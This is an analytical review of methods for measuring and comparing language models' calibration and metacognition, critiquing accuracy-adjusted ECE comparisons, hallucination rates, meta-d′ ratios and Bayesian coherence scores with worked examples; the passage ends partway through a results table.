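The study compared small and large versions of Qwen2.5 (7 and 72 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion) and GPT-OSS (20 and 120 billion). It also compared the same Qwen3 and GPT-OSS models with more and less thinking before the answer. The questions came from two factual datasets, FreshQA and TriviaQA, and three that need more reasoning, GPQA Diamond, LiveBench and MMLU-Pro. For each combination, the study measured confidence in three ways, using the number the model stated, the probability it gave to "true", and the agreement among ten samples.

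In the study, a ranking reversal is a case where the model with the better raw score has the worse adjusted score. For pairs that differed in size, the reversal rate ranged from 0% to 53% (eight of 15 combinations of pair and dataset), depending on the score, the elicitation method and the type of comparison. For thinking versus non-thinking modes, the rate reached 65% in the shared-pool comparison using agreement among samples. Overall, 265 of 720 comparisons (37%) reversed.

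The two Qwen2.5 models on TriviaQA show how much can depend on the type of comparison. The larger model got 71.7% of the questions right and the smaller one 41.4%. These are their ECEs for stated confidence:

| | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 72B | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.328 | 0.206 | 72B |
| Shared-outcome | 0.270 | 0.276 | 7B |
| Reweighted | 0.328 | 0.400 | 7B |
| Shared-pool | 0.284 | 0.186 | 72B |

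Reversals were much more common when the models' accuracies differed by more than ten percentage points, but they did not keep getting more common as the gap grew. They also appeared on tasks with partial credit. On the programming benchmark APPS, each program's score was the share of tests it passed. The larger Qwen2.5 model's raw ECE was better by 0.080, but after reweighting, the smaller model's was better by 0.085.

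Some of these reversals could be sampling noise, so Yang and colleagues recalculated every score on 2,000 random resamples of the questions, using the same questions for both models each time. The median reversal persisted in 91.9% of the resamples, but only 122 of the 265 persisted in at least 95%. A stricter test counted a reversal only if the 95% intervals for the raw and adjusted differences lay on opposite sides of zero. Of 120 combinations of model pair, dataset and elicitation method, 31 had a reversal in ECE that passed this test and 45 had one in the Brier score, compared with 86 and 84 without it. Sampling noise therefore cannot explain the whole pattern, but many individual reversals are uncertain.

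Yang and colleagues recommend the reweighted comparison as the default because it uses the full sample and, in 79.2% of cases, matches the shared-outcome comparison on whether the ranking reverses. They would use the shared-outcome comparison to corroborate it and the shared-pool comparison as a diagnostic.

### A perfectly calibrated model can lose

That default has a serious problem, because it can make a perfectly calibrated model score worse than an overconfident one. In an invented example that is not from the paper, model A is right 90% of the time and always states 90% confidence, so its ECE is 0. Model B is right 60% of the time and always states 75%, so its ECE is 0.15. To bring A down to 60% accuracy, the evaluator gives each correct answer a weight of 0.6/0.9, or two thirds, and each wrong answer a weight of 0.4/0.1, or 4. A's stated confidence is still 90%, but its weighted accuracy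 is now 60%, so its ECE rises to 0.30, twice B's.

The Brier score has the same problem. A's rises from 0.09 to 0.33 after reweighting, which is worse than B's 0.2625.

By weighting answers according to whether they turned out to be correct, the evaluator changes how often A counts as right without changing its confidence. For a calibrated model, the odds of being correct at each level of confidence become

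weighted odds = original odds × [a_B / (1 − a_B)] ÷ [a_A / (1 − a_A)]

In the example, the multiplier is 1.5/9, or one sixth, so odds of 9:1 (90%) become 1.5:1 (60%). If A had given some answers 80% confidence and been right about 80% of them, its weighted accuracy on those answers would be 40%. Reweighting to a lower accuracy makes any calibrated model look overconfident at every confidence level except 0% and 100%.

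The method can also make a badly calibrated model look well calibrated. If A were right 90% of the time but always stated 60% confidence, its raw ECE would be 0.30 and its reweighted ECE would be 0.

The winner also depends on the accuracy that the evaluator chooses as the target. If a model always states the same confidence, its weighted ECE is the distance between that confidence and the target, and its actual accuracy has no effect. B therefore wins at a target of 60%, with a weighted ECE of 0.15 against A's 0.30. If the evaluator reweighted B up to 90%, A would win, with 0 against B's 0.15. The two models tie at 82.5%. Yang and colleagues use the weaker model's accuracy as the target, which is the target at which a calibrated stronger model does worst.

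The paper's own results include a case with accuracies close to these. On LiveBench, GPT-OSS-20B was right 89.5% of the time with high reasoning effort and 59.5% with low effort. The high-effort mode had the better raw ECE for stated confidence, 0.063 against 0.089. Reweighting made each of its wrong answers count 5.8 times as much as each correct one, which raised its ECE to 0.148, worse than the low-effort mode's. The high-effort mode still did better in the shared-outcome and shared-pool comparisons.

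### Is the shared-outcome comparison any better?

The shared-outcome comparison also selects answers by whether they were correct, so it has the same fault, usually in a milder form. In the invented example, suppose A also gets right every question that B gets right. Both models are then right on 60 of the 100 questions and both wrong on 10, so each has an accuracy of 86% on the 70 questions that remain. A's ECE is 0.04 and B's is 0.11, so A still scores better, though no longer perfectly.

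Comparing two models only on questions that both get right or both get wrong holds accuracy equal, but it can make the better-calibrated model look worse. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, model A gets 80 right and always states 80% confidence, while model B gets only 40 of those 80 right and always states 60%. On all 100 questions, A's expected calibration error (ECE) is 0 and B's is 0.20. Both models are right on 40 questions and wrong on 20, so each has an accuracy of 67% on those 60. On this subset, A's ECE is 0.13 and B's is 0.07.

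Real pairs can look much like this. On TriviaQA, Yang and colleagues kept 1,003 of the 1,500 questions for the two Qwen2.5 models. Together with the models' accuracies, this implies that the larger model alone was right on about 32% of the questions and the smaller model alone on about 1%. So nearly all the discarded questions were ones that only the larger model got right. Discarding them lowered the larger model's accuracy from 72% to 60% and raised the smaller model's from 41% to 60%. Since both models were overconfident, this change alone would worsen the larger model's ECE and improve the smaller one's. The shared-outcome and reweighted comparisons often agree, but their agreement is weak corroboration because both can go wrong for this same reason.

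One advantage of the shared-outcome comparison is that it compares the models on errors they both make, so a stronger model can't look less overconfident just because it fails only on hard questions.

But greater confidence in shared errors is not necessarily a fault. Suppose that on each of 100 questions, model A has an 80% chance of being right and reports 80% confidence, while model B has a 40% chance and reports 40%. Both are perfectly calibrated. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 12 questions, and A's confidence on those will be twice B's. A was not overconfident on these questions, because it had an 80% chance of getting each one right. A forecaster who correctly gives a 90% chance of rain will also seem overconfident to someone who checks only the dry days.

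### Do the paper's appendices answer this?

The proof in Appendix A shows that if two models have the same distributions of confidence on right and wrong answers, a difference in accuracy alone makes their scores differ. It doesn't show that the reweighted ranking is the right one, and its assumption rules out the most important case, in which both models are calibrated but differ in accuracy. As a calibrated model becomes more accurate, these distributions have to change, unless it states only 0% or 100%.

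The same appendix gives the exact condition under which holding accuracy equal reverses two models' ranking on the Brier score. The raw difference between their scores equals the difference at a common accuracy plus a term for their different proportions of right and wrong answers. The ranking reverses when the second term has the opposite sign to the first and is larger in magnitude. The algebra is correct, but it also applies to the invented example, where the reversal is misleading.

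Appendix B justifies the weights by analogy with causal inference, under a condition called conditional exchangeability. For A, this means that if its accuracy fell to 60%, its confidence on correct answers would keep the same distribution, and so would its confidence on wrong ones. A model that becomes less sure when questions get harder will often violate this condition. If A were given questions it answers correctly only 60% of the time and lowered its confidence to 60%, its ECE would be 0, not 0.30. Yang and colleagues state the condition as an assumption and don't test it in the appendix.

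The reweighted score is therefore narrower than "calibration with accuracy held equal". It is the score A would get if it became less accurate while its confidence on right answers and its confidence on wrong answers each stayed the same. It may be reasonable to worry that this would happen to a model whose stated confidence hardly changes, but checking requires testing the model on harder questions.

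Reweighting also can't distinguish random errors from systematic ones. If A has a 90% chance of answering each question correctly, its ten errors in 100 are chance, and 90% is the right confidence throughout. If A is certain to get 90 questions right and the other ten wrong, a constant 90% misses the difference between the two groups. The reweighted ECE is 0.30 in both cases.

The shared-pool comparison avoids these problems because the evaluator doesn't weight or discard answers based on either model's performance. But it doesn't control for differences in the models' knowledge. A model that has learned the capital of Australia can give "Canberra" a high probability and "Sydney" a low one, whichever model wrote those answers, and a model that has learned more facts will do this more often. The 72-billion-parameter model's lead on TriviaQA in this comparison is therefore good evidence that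 it is better at judging answers, but weak evidence that it is better at recognizing the limits of its own knowledge.

ACE does support the more modest conclusion that many of the larger models' raw advantages depended on their having more correct answers, and would have disappeared if the models had made more mistakes with the same confidence. Some reversals would occur even if every larger model were perfectly calibrated, so the reversal rate is not the share of raw rankings that were wrong.

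### Scoring only the questions a model fails

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, publishes a score that also covers only failures. It comes from a test of factual recall that lets models decline to answer, which Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced in *AA-Omniscience* with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, which include partial answers and refusals. The rate is meant to show how often a model guesses when it doesn't know.

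Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives the rate in October 2026 as 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives it as 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Astra had the second-highest accuracy on the same test, behind Claude Fable 5.2, so it combined wide knowledge with frequent guessing.

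A model that knows more facts does not necessarily have a lower rate, so the rate is useful alongside ECE. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates on the test, at 8%. A developer can also change the rate a great deal without adding much knowledge. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly.

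The rate still doesn't compare models on the same questions, because it includes only the questions each model fails. Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% correctly at its highest setting, so its rate is based on the other 21%. A model with 40% accuracy would have a rate based on 60% of the questions, including many that Fable answers correctly. Stronger models are therefore judged on harder questions, some of which may be hard because a wrong answer looks convincing.

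Learning more can raise or lower the rate. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, gets 30 wrong and declines 20. Its rate is 30/50, or 60%. If a new version learns the answers to 15 of the declined questions and still makes the same 30 mistakes, its rate rises to 30/35, or 86%. If it instead learns the answers to 15 of the questions the old version got wrong, its rate falls to 15/35, or 43%.

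The hallucination rate is also a poor guide to how many false answers a user will see. Fable's net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, is 67. Its accuracy is 79%, so about 12% of its answers are wrong and its hallucination rate must be near 57%. A model with the same rate but 40% accuracy would answer about 34% of the questions wrongly. Reports of the hallucination rate should therefore include accuracy.

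### Fixing difficulty in advance

A safer way to control for difficulty is to measure it before testing either model. The evaluator could sort questions into difficulty levels by how often people, or a panel of unrelated models, answer them correctly. Since the levels don't depend on A's and B's answers, sorting by them doesn't distort calibration the way sorting by outcome does.

Comparing the models within each difficulty level shows whether their confidence follows difficulty. If model A's accuracy falls from 90% on one level to 60% on a harder one, its average confidence should also fall by about 30 points. If it states 90% confidence on both, it is overconfident on the harder level, which a score from the easier level alone would have hidden. The stronger model will usually still be right more often within a level, so this comparison doesn't make the models equally accurate.

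The evaluator can also choose different questions for each model so that both reach the same accuracy. Suppose B gets 60% right on level 2, while A gets 90% right there and 60% on level 4. Comparing A on level 4 with B on level 2 holds accuracy at 60% without reweighting. If A's stated confidence is 60% on the harder questions, its ECE is 0. If its stated confidence stays at 90%, its ECE is 0.30, which is the result reweighting would have assumed. The evaluator can also test the assumption in Appendix B directly by checking whether A's confidence on correct answers, and on wrong ones, is the same at both levels.

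The evaluator should choose the difficulty levels with a pilot test and then use new questions for the comparison. Building A's hard set from the individual questions it got wrong in the pilot would bring back selection by outcome. If A has a 75% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly, it will miss about 250 that are no harder than the rest, and on a second attempt it will get about three quarters of those right.

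The main weakness of equal-accuracy sets is that the models answer different questions. Level 4 may have longer questions than level 2, or more law and less geography, and either difference could affect confidence. Balancing the topics and formats helps, as does repeating the comparison at several accuracies. If one model is better calibrated at 50%, 60% and 70%, its lead probably doesn't come from one odd set. Signal-detection measures try to separate skill at a task from skill at spotting one's own errors, so they can be used with the same questions for both models.

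### Scoring confidence against expected accuracy

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model may answer a question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. ECE and the Brier score normally use a single attempt. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, propose comparing confidence with the model's expected accuracy on the question, which is the share of attempts that would be correct if the model answered it indefinitely. They call this capability calibration. (Their paper is separate from ACE, although the first authors share a surname.)

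If s is the model's confidence that it can answer a question and μ is its expected accuracy, the new Brier score is the average of (s − μ)². Yang, Wu and colleagues prove that

capability Brier = expected ordinary Brier − average of μ(1 − μ)

The last term is the variance caused by the randomness of the answers. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering a question correctly and states 70%. Its expected ordinary Brier score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, even though no better forecast was possible before it answered. The variance is also 0.21, so its capability score is 0.

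One of their experiments shows how little a single attempt can reveal. They tried to predict whether Qwen3-8B would solve a mathematics problem at least once in 64 attempts. Predictions from the result of one attempt had a mean squared error of 0.154. A simple classifier they had trained to predict expected accuracy from the model's internal activations had an error of only 0.013, without seeing any attempts.

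Measuring expected accuracy takes many answers to each question. Yang, Wu and colleagues drew 100 answers per question from three models on seven datasets. For a question with a true expected accuracy of 70%, an estimate from 100 answers has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points. They also asked the models to state their confidence on each question before answering it. On TriviaQA, gpt-oss-20b's stated confidence had a capability Brier score of 0.120 (lower is better), compared with 0.246 for Qwen3-8B and 0.272 for Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. On AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B scored 0.409, which was worse than the 0.280 expected from picking its confidence at random.

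Capability calibration removes the luck of a single attempt, but it doesn't hold accuracy equal. In the earlier example, two models always state 90% confidence, but one has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly and the other has an 85% chance. Their capability scores are 0.09 and 0.0025. That gap is smaller than the 0.20 between their ordinary Brier scores, but the more accurate model still scores better even though both state the same confidence. So gpt-oss-20b's lead over the other two models could partly reflect higher accuracy. Capability calibration also measures something different from ordinary calibration. It suits someone deciding whether to send a question to a model, or how many attempts to request. For someone deciding whether to trust an answer they already have, Yang, Wu and colleagues recommend ordinary calibration.

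Expected accuracy could still help an evaluator match two models on the same questions. The evaluator would sample each model many times on every question, keep the questions on which their success rates are close, and then score their confidence against new samples. A model that states its true chance of success on each question would keep its perfect score, because the evaluator selected the questions without looking at the new answers. A model that always states 90% could do badly, but only if its chance of answering the selected questions correctly was lower than that. However, the stronger model has no advantage on the selected questions, so they may be unusual, and a result on them may not carry over to the rest of the test.

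## Measuring self-knowledge separately from task skill

Psychologists have a similar problem when they compare people. Someone who does well on a memory test may also seem better at knowing which of their answers are right. Researchers call this second ability metacognition and want to measure it separately from memory. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) distinguishes three things. Bias is how confident a person tends to be overall. Sensitivity is how well their confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. Efficiency is their sensitivity given how well they do the task. The claim that a stronger model is better at knowing when it is right is mainly about efficiency, and evaluators have borrowed the psychologists' measures to test it.

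### ROC area and why skill affects it

The usual measure of sensitivity is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). Suppose a model gives two right answers, with 90% and 60% confidence, and two wrong ones, with 70% and 30%. There are four ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one, and the right answer has the higher confidence in three of them, so the AUROC is 0.75.

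To draw the curve, the evaluator picks a cut-off and counts every answer at or above it as high-confidence. The hit rate is the share of right answers with high confidence, and the false-alarm rate is the share of wrong answers with high confidence. Lowering the cut-off step by step gives these points:

| Cut-off | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 60% | 1 | 0.5 |
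| 30% | 1 | 1 |

When we plot the hit rate (vertical) against the false-alarm rate (horizontal), the area under the line through these points is also 0.75. This area, called the ROC area, depends only on the order of the confidences. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) gives the example of someone who states 100% confidence on every right answer and 99% on every wrong one. That person's ROC area is 1, the maximum, although they are badly overconfident.

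Higher accuracy alone doesn't raise the ROC area, as the earlier comparison of models with 60% and 85% accuracy showed. But a more skilled model usually distributes its confidence differently. In *Measuring metacognitive performance*, Guggenmos (2021) explains that even an ideal judge of its own answers can't tell which of its guesses will be right, and one with less task skill has to guess more often.

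Suppose two models answer 100 questions with two options each. Both state 100% when they know the answer and 50% when they are guessing, and they can always tell which. The stronger model knows 80 answers and guesses the other 20, getting 10 of those right. Its ROC area is 0.94. The weaker model knows 20 and guesses 80, getting 40 of those right, and its area is 0.67. The areas differ even though both models have perfect self-knowledge. Reweighting the answers to equalise accuracy, as ACE does, would leave both areas unchanged, because the area doesn't depend on how many right and wrong answers there are.

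### d′, meta-d′ and their ratio

To correct for skill, psychologists use signal detection theory, which they developed to study how well people detect faint signals. It applies to tasks with two possible answers. In one of Servajean and Servajean's tasks, a model reads a sentence and decides whether someone has deleted a "the" from it. The hit rate is now the share of altered sentences that the model calls altered, and the false-alarm rate is the share of unaltered sentences that it calls altered. Skill at the task is

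d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. With 84% hits and 16% false alarms, the two z values are about 1 and −1, so d′ is about 2. A model that says "altered" more readily will have more hits and more false alarms. If the evidence for both kinds of sentence follows normal curves of equal width, d′ stays the same.

Meta-d′, which Maniscalco and Lau introduced in 2012, puts confidence on the same scale as d′. An ideal observer bases its confidence on all the evidence behind its answer. Fleming and Lau explain that this observer's d′ and its bias towards one of the two answers completely determine its confidence ROC curve. An evaluator can therefore calculate meta-d′, the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce a model's actual confidence ratings. Dividing meta-d′ by the model's actual d′ gives a measure of efficiency.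 If a model has a d′ of 2, but its confidence is only as informative as that of an ideal observer with a d′ of 1.4, the ratio is 0.7. Fleming and Lau interpret this as a loss of 30% of the available evidence between the decision and the confidence judgment.

Servajean and Servajean applied the ratio to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. Besides finding deleted words, the models judged whether a text was positive or negative and whether a sentence came from speech or writing. They rated their confidence from 1 to 5 on at least 10,000 sentences per task. The ratios ran from about 0.65 to 0.90, so every model's confidence fell short of the ideal. Across the nine combinations of model and task, ROC area had a rank correlation of 0.9 with d′. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek, ROC area differed significantly between tasks, in line with d′, but the ratio didn't.

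The two measures can rank results differently. Mistral had a higher ratio on speech and writing than DeepSeek had on positive and negative texts, but a lower ROC area. That comparison, however, changes both the model and the task. When the researchers compared models on the same task, ROC area generally gave the same ranking as the ratio, even on the deleted-word task, where GPT-5's d′ was more than twice that of either other model. Their results are therefore better evidence that ROC area is misleading across tasks than that it misranks models on a single task.

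### Is the ratio independent of skill?

Psychologists adopted the ratio largely because they expected it to be independent of task skill, but later work found that it does depend on skill to some extent. Guggenmos analysed a public collection of confidence experiments with 6,912 participants and found that the ratio fell by about 0.08 for each extra unit of d′. In his simulations with moderate noise in the confidence reports, the ratio also dropped towards zero as performance approached chance.

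*A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) compared 17 measures using data from people doing two-choice visual tasks. From the hardest condition to the easiest, ROC area rose by an average of 2.29 standard deviations, while the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ fell by 0.18. Rahnev concluded that no measure is perfect but that the ratio is still a good default. Some researchers subtract d′ from meta-d′ instead of dividing, but this overcorrects for skill. If confidence is random, meta-d′ is zero and the difference is −d′, so the more skilled model looks worse.

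The main danger for language models is that a small model that barely beats chance could get a low or erratic ratio for that reason alone, which would make the larger model look better by comparison. Rahnev recommends tasks with a d′ above 1, or about 69% accuracy, and Guggenmos recommends about 80% accuracy and at least 400 trials. These figures come from experiments on people, and nobody has established how well they apply to language models.

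Mixing easy and hard questions also raises the ratio, because it is easier to match confidence to correctness when some questions are obviously harder than others. Most language-model benchmarks mix difficulties, so a high ratio on one of them may reflect a model's ability to recognise hard questions rather than to spot its errors among equally hard ones. An evaluator who sorts the questions by difficulty in advance can calculate the ratio separately at each level.

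Skill and self-knowledge may also really be correlated. Guggenmos warns that adjusting statistically for task performance could then remove a true difference in metacognition. This is the mediator problem again, and it arises whichever measure is used.

### Metacognitive information

Many tests of language models use open-ended questions, which offer no pair of alternatives from which to calculate d′. Dayan (2023), in *Metacognitive Information Theory*, proposed a measure that doesn't need one. He asks how much a person's confidence tells us about whether they are right. *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognitive Efficiency* (2025) describes the idea as a communication system, in which a "rater" sends information about the accuracy of an "actor". One normalised version is

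metacognitive information = I(correct; confidence) / H(correct)

H(correct) is the entropy of correctness, which measures how uncertain we are about whether an answer is right before we see the model's confidence. It is 1 bit if the model is right half the time and 0 if it is always right or always wrong. I(correct; confidence) is the mutual information, which measures how much seeing the confidence reduces that uncertainty on average. Dividing I(correct; confidence) by H(correct) gives 0 if confidence is unrelated to correctness and 1 if we can always determine from the confidence whether the answer is right.

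Dividing by the entropy doesn't remove the effect of skill. In the guessing example, the stronger model is right 90% of the time, so H(correct) is 0.469 bits. After we see its confidence, the 80 answers it knows leave no uncertainty and the 20 guesses leave 1 bit each, an average of 0.20 bits. The reduction is 0.269 bits, which gives a score of 0.57. The weaker model's score is (0.971 − 0.80) / 0.971, or 0.18. Both models know exactly which answers they know, but the stronger one scores about three times as high. This happens because the entropy includes uncertainty about whether guesses are right, which even perfect self-knowledge can't remove. The problem should be smaller on open-ended questions, where guesses are rarely right.

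The measure also needs plenty of data. The four answers in the first example had four different confidences, so each confidence identifies one answer and the score is a perfect 1, even though the ROC area is only 0.75. Evaluators reduce this bias by grouping confidences into a few bins and subtracting the score they get after randomly shuffling confidences among the answers. The measure also ignores whether higher confidence goes with right or wrong answers. A model that was always more confident when wrong could also score 1, but its ROC area would be 0, so reporting both is useful.

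### A study and its two corrections

*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) used these measures to test whether more accurate models have more informative confidence. It compared four open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama 3 in its base and instruction-tuned versions, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2. Each model answered 5,000 factual questions from TriviaQA and 3,000 from Natural Questions at seven temperatures (settings for how random the model's word choice is), for a total of 224,000 trials. It measured confidence as the average log probability of the tokens in each answer. The model comparisons below use a temperature of 1.

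An early version of the paper used the meta-d′ ratio. Because the questions were open-ended, Cacioli treated "right" and "wrong" as the two kinds of stimulus and the level of confidence as the model's response. But d′ then measured how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, which is also what meta-d′ measures. Both came from the same table of correctness against confidence, so their ratio was bound to be near 1 whatever the model's self-knowledge. The small remaining differences reflected the shape of each model's confidence distribution. Before using the ratio, an evaluator should check that the model itself makes a two-way choice separate from its confidence, because labelling its answers "right" and "wrong" afterwards doesn't create one.

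Cacioli replaced the ratio with metacognitive information and found that more accurate models had less informative confidence, with a rank correlation of −1.00 on TriviaQA, but this result depended on a faulty scorer. The scorer looked for an exact match with an accepted answer, then for a closely similar string, and it often rejected correct answers inside longer sentences. Cacioli compared its marks with 1,200 human judgments and found that it had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's.

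An error of this size can outweigh a real difference between models. Suppose two models are both right 80% of the time, and the scorer never accepts a wrong answer. If the scorer marks 53% of the first model's right answers as wrong, and 26% of the second's, their measured accuracies are 38% and 59%. If both models state 80% confidence on every answer, the first seems overconfident by 42 points and the second by 21, although both are perfectly calibrated.

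Cacioli changed the scorer to accept any response that contained an accepted answer as consecutive words. This raised the scorer's agreement with human judges from 0.76 to 0.86. The table gives the results before and after the correction.

| | Accuracy, TriviaQA | Metacognitive information, TriviaQA | Metacognitive information, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 base | 42.8% → 47.8% | 0.292 → 0.300 | 0.140 → 0.145 |
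| Mistral | 42.7% → 56.0% | 0.328 → 0.206 | 0.243 → 0.085 |
| Llama 3 instruct | 54.3% → 58.4% | 0.276 → 0.263 | 0.192 → 0.157 |
| Gemma 2 | 60.0% → 62.7% | 0.143 → 0.151 | 0.108 → 0.108 |

Mistral, the most verbose model, fell from first to third on TriviaQA and from first to last on Natural Questions. Scoring errors unrelated to confidence would have made its confidence look less informative, not more. So the errors were probably concentrated among its less confident answers, which would mean its confidence partly predicted whether the scorer would recognise an answer.

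In a companion study, *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) had already reported that the same scorer missed 30.1% of correct answers overall, but argued that this left the order of the conditions unchanged because a model gives the same verbose answers at every temperature. That may be reasonable for one model at different temperatures, but it fails for models that differ in how much they write. An average miss rate hides differences between models, so the evaluator should have people mark a sample of each model's answers, without knowing which model wrote them, and compare the miss rates. Even the corrected scorer needs this check, because 18.4% of the answers it still rejects are correct, and that rate varies by a factor of 2.4 between models.

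### What four models can show

After the correction, the rank correlation between accuracy and metacognitive information was −0.80 on TriviaQA and 0.00 on Natural Questions. Cacioli withdrew the claim that the two are inversely related. In his figures, Mistral's confidence was the least informative on Natural Questions, which contradicts a claim he kept, that Gemma's was the least informative on both datasets.

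Four models were too few to give the original claim much support anyway. If accuracy and metacognitive information were unrelated, four models would still produce a rank correlation of at least 0.80 in either direction a third of the time, and a perfect one a twelfth of the time. The correlation of −1.00 also depended on Mistral and the Llama 3 base model differing in accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, or about five questions. Asking more questions makes each model's score more precise, but there are still only four models, two of which are versions of Llama 3. With ten independent models, a rank correlation would need to reach about 0.65 to be significant at the 5% level.

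Findings that hold within each model are more reliable. Confidence was least informative on science and technology for all four models. For three of them, raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1 lowered accuracy but hardly changed metacognitive information.

Cacioli also measured how much accuracy improved when he kept only the half of the answers with the highest confidence. These gains ranked the models in exactly the same order as metacognitive information did, but the agreement adds little because both measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones in the same data. The accuracies themselves matter more to a user. Gemma was more accurate than Llama 3 instruct over all the questions (62.7% to 58.4%), but Llama 3 instruct was more accurate on each model's most confident half (82.8% to 80.1%). Someone who can send the uncertain half elsewhere should therefore prefer Llama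 3 instruct, despite its lower overall accuracy.

In *Metacognition in LLMs*, a broad review, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) still cite the withdrawn early ratio results as evidence that ROC area and the ratio rank models in opposite orders. They also report that larger models generally do better on measures of metacognition, but caution that this rests on few data points, mostly from models below 9 billion parameters or commercial models of undisclosed size. One study found that in some families of reasoning models, the smallest model was best at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, but the study used only digit-manipulation tasks.

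### The effect of the confidence scale

The scale on which a model reports its confidence also affects its measured self-knowledge. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) tested six main models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on three datasets. On the usual scale from 0 to 100, each model's three most common numbers made up between 78% and 92% of its reports. Gemini reported "100" on 68% of questions but answered only 79% of those correctly. A scale from 0 to 20 gave every model a higher meta-d′ ratio. GPT-5.2's rose from 0.92 to 0.95 and Llama 4 Maverick's from 0.82 to 0.89.

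Dai and Wang also calculated d′ from correctness and confidence, the problem that invalidated Cacioli's ratios, so their ratios may not measure efficiency either. Their comparison of scales is more reliable than the ratios, because accuracy stayed about the same when the scale changed and meta-d′ also rose for every model. However, they calculated meta-d′ from a fixed cut-off near the top of the scale, so part of the change may come from where the coarser scale's numbers fall around that cut-off. Comparing ROC areas would help to check this.

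Changing only the number of steps on the scale, from 0–5 up to 0–100, barely changed the order of the models. But on a scale from 60 to 100, all six main models had lower ratios, and Qwen3-235B fell from third place to fifth. Evaluators should therefore use the same scale for every model, avoid scales that start high, and be wary of comparing ratios from studies that used different scales.

### Choosing a measure

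ROC area is the right measure when a user relies on a model's confidence to decide which answers to trust or which to pass to a person. It works on any task with right and wrong answers, and it needs no bins. When models answer the same questions, a higher area means that a model's confidence better separates its own right answers from its wrong ones, whatever the cause. The user also needs each model's accuracy on the answers they would keep, since a model can have the higher area and still make more mistakes.

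The meta-d′ ratio is better for a claim about self-knowledge, as long as the task has a real two-way choice and the models score well above chance but not nearly perfectly. Evaluators can sometimes create such a task by converting multiple-choice questions into two-option ones, as Liu and colleagues describe doing before applying a similar ratio. The conclusion would be more convincing if the meta-d′ ratio and ROC area agreed, because skill affects the two so differently.

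Metacognitive information suits open-ended questions when the evaluator wants to know how much of the uncertainty about correctness a model's confidence removes. It may add little for ranking models. In Cacioli's study, it ranked the four models in the same order as ROC area, a simpler measure, on both datasets. Neither measure fully corrects for skill, so the safer way to compare self-knowledge on open-ended questions is to calculate ROC area on sets of questions, chosen in advance, on which the models are about equally accurate.

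## Testing a model's updates against its own probabilities

The scores discussed so far measure a model's confidence in its own answers. Scoring how a model responds to evidence is harder because the correct update is often unknown. Nobody can say exactly how much the remark "I prefer reading social observers" should raise the odds that the speaker's favourite author is Jane Austen. An evaluator can avoid this problem by checking only whether the model's update agrees with the likelihoods the model itself assigns.

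### The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient

The remark about social observers comes from the test that Imran and colleagues published in July 2025. Each case in the test has a short conversation history, a piece of evidence and two competing classes, such as two novelists. The researchers read three probabilities for each novelist from separate prompts, all of which begin with the history:

- For the prior, the prompt continues "My favourite author is", and they record the probability that the name comes next.
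- For the likelihood, the prompt states the favourite author and continues "I prefer reading". They record the probability of "social observers".
- For the posterior, the evidence comes first, then "My favourite author is", and they again record the probability of the name.

They get the probability of a name or phrase by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. They then calculate two quantities for the pair of novelists:

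expected update = log of the likelihood ratio

observed update = log posterior odds − log prior odds

Suppose a model gives "social observers" a probability of 0.3% after Austen and 0.1% after Shakespeare. The likelihood ratio is 3, so the expected update is log 3, or 1.10. If the odds of Austen against Shakespeare go from 1:4 before the evidence to 1:2 after it, the observed update is log 2, or 0.69. The update is in the right direction but smaller than the model's own likelihoods imply.

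The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient (BCC) is the correlation between expected and observed updates across all cases. It compares changes in the odds rather than posterior odds because the expected and observed posteriors both contain the prior, so they can correlate strongly even when a model ignores the evidence. Suppose a model's posterior always equals its prior. If the log prior odds have a variance of 4 across cases, and the log likelihood ratios are independent of them with a variance of 1, the model's log posterior odds would still correlate at 0.89 with those that Bayes' rule requires.

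A correlation doesn't measure whether the updates are the right size. A model that always moved a third as far as its likelihoods required would still have a BCC of 1. Imran and colleagues therefore also plotted the observed updates against the expected ones and fitted a line, which would have a slope of 1 if the model updated perfectly.

### Larger models scored higher

The researchers chose ten categories, and GPT-4o wrote the test items for them. Each category has at least five classes, 20 pieces of evidence and three histories, which gives 6,460 cases. The table compares a smaller and a larger model from each of the five families.

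| Family | Parameters (billions) | BCC | Slope | Updates in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 → 1.6 | 0.477 → 0.595 | 0.351 → 0.329 | 64.4% → 67.9% |
| Pythia | 0.21 → 12.0 | 0.505 → 0.681 | 0.340 → 0.396 | 63.7% → 73.7% |
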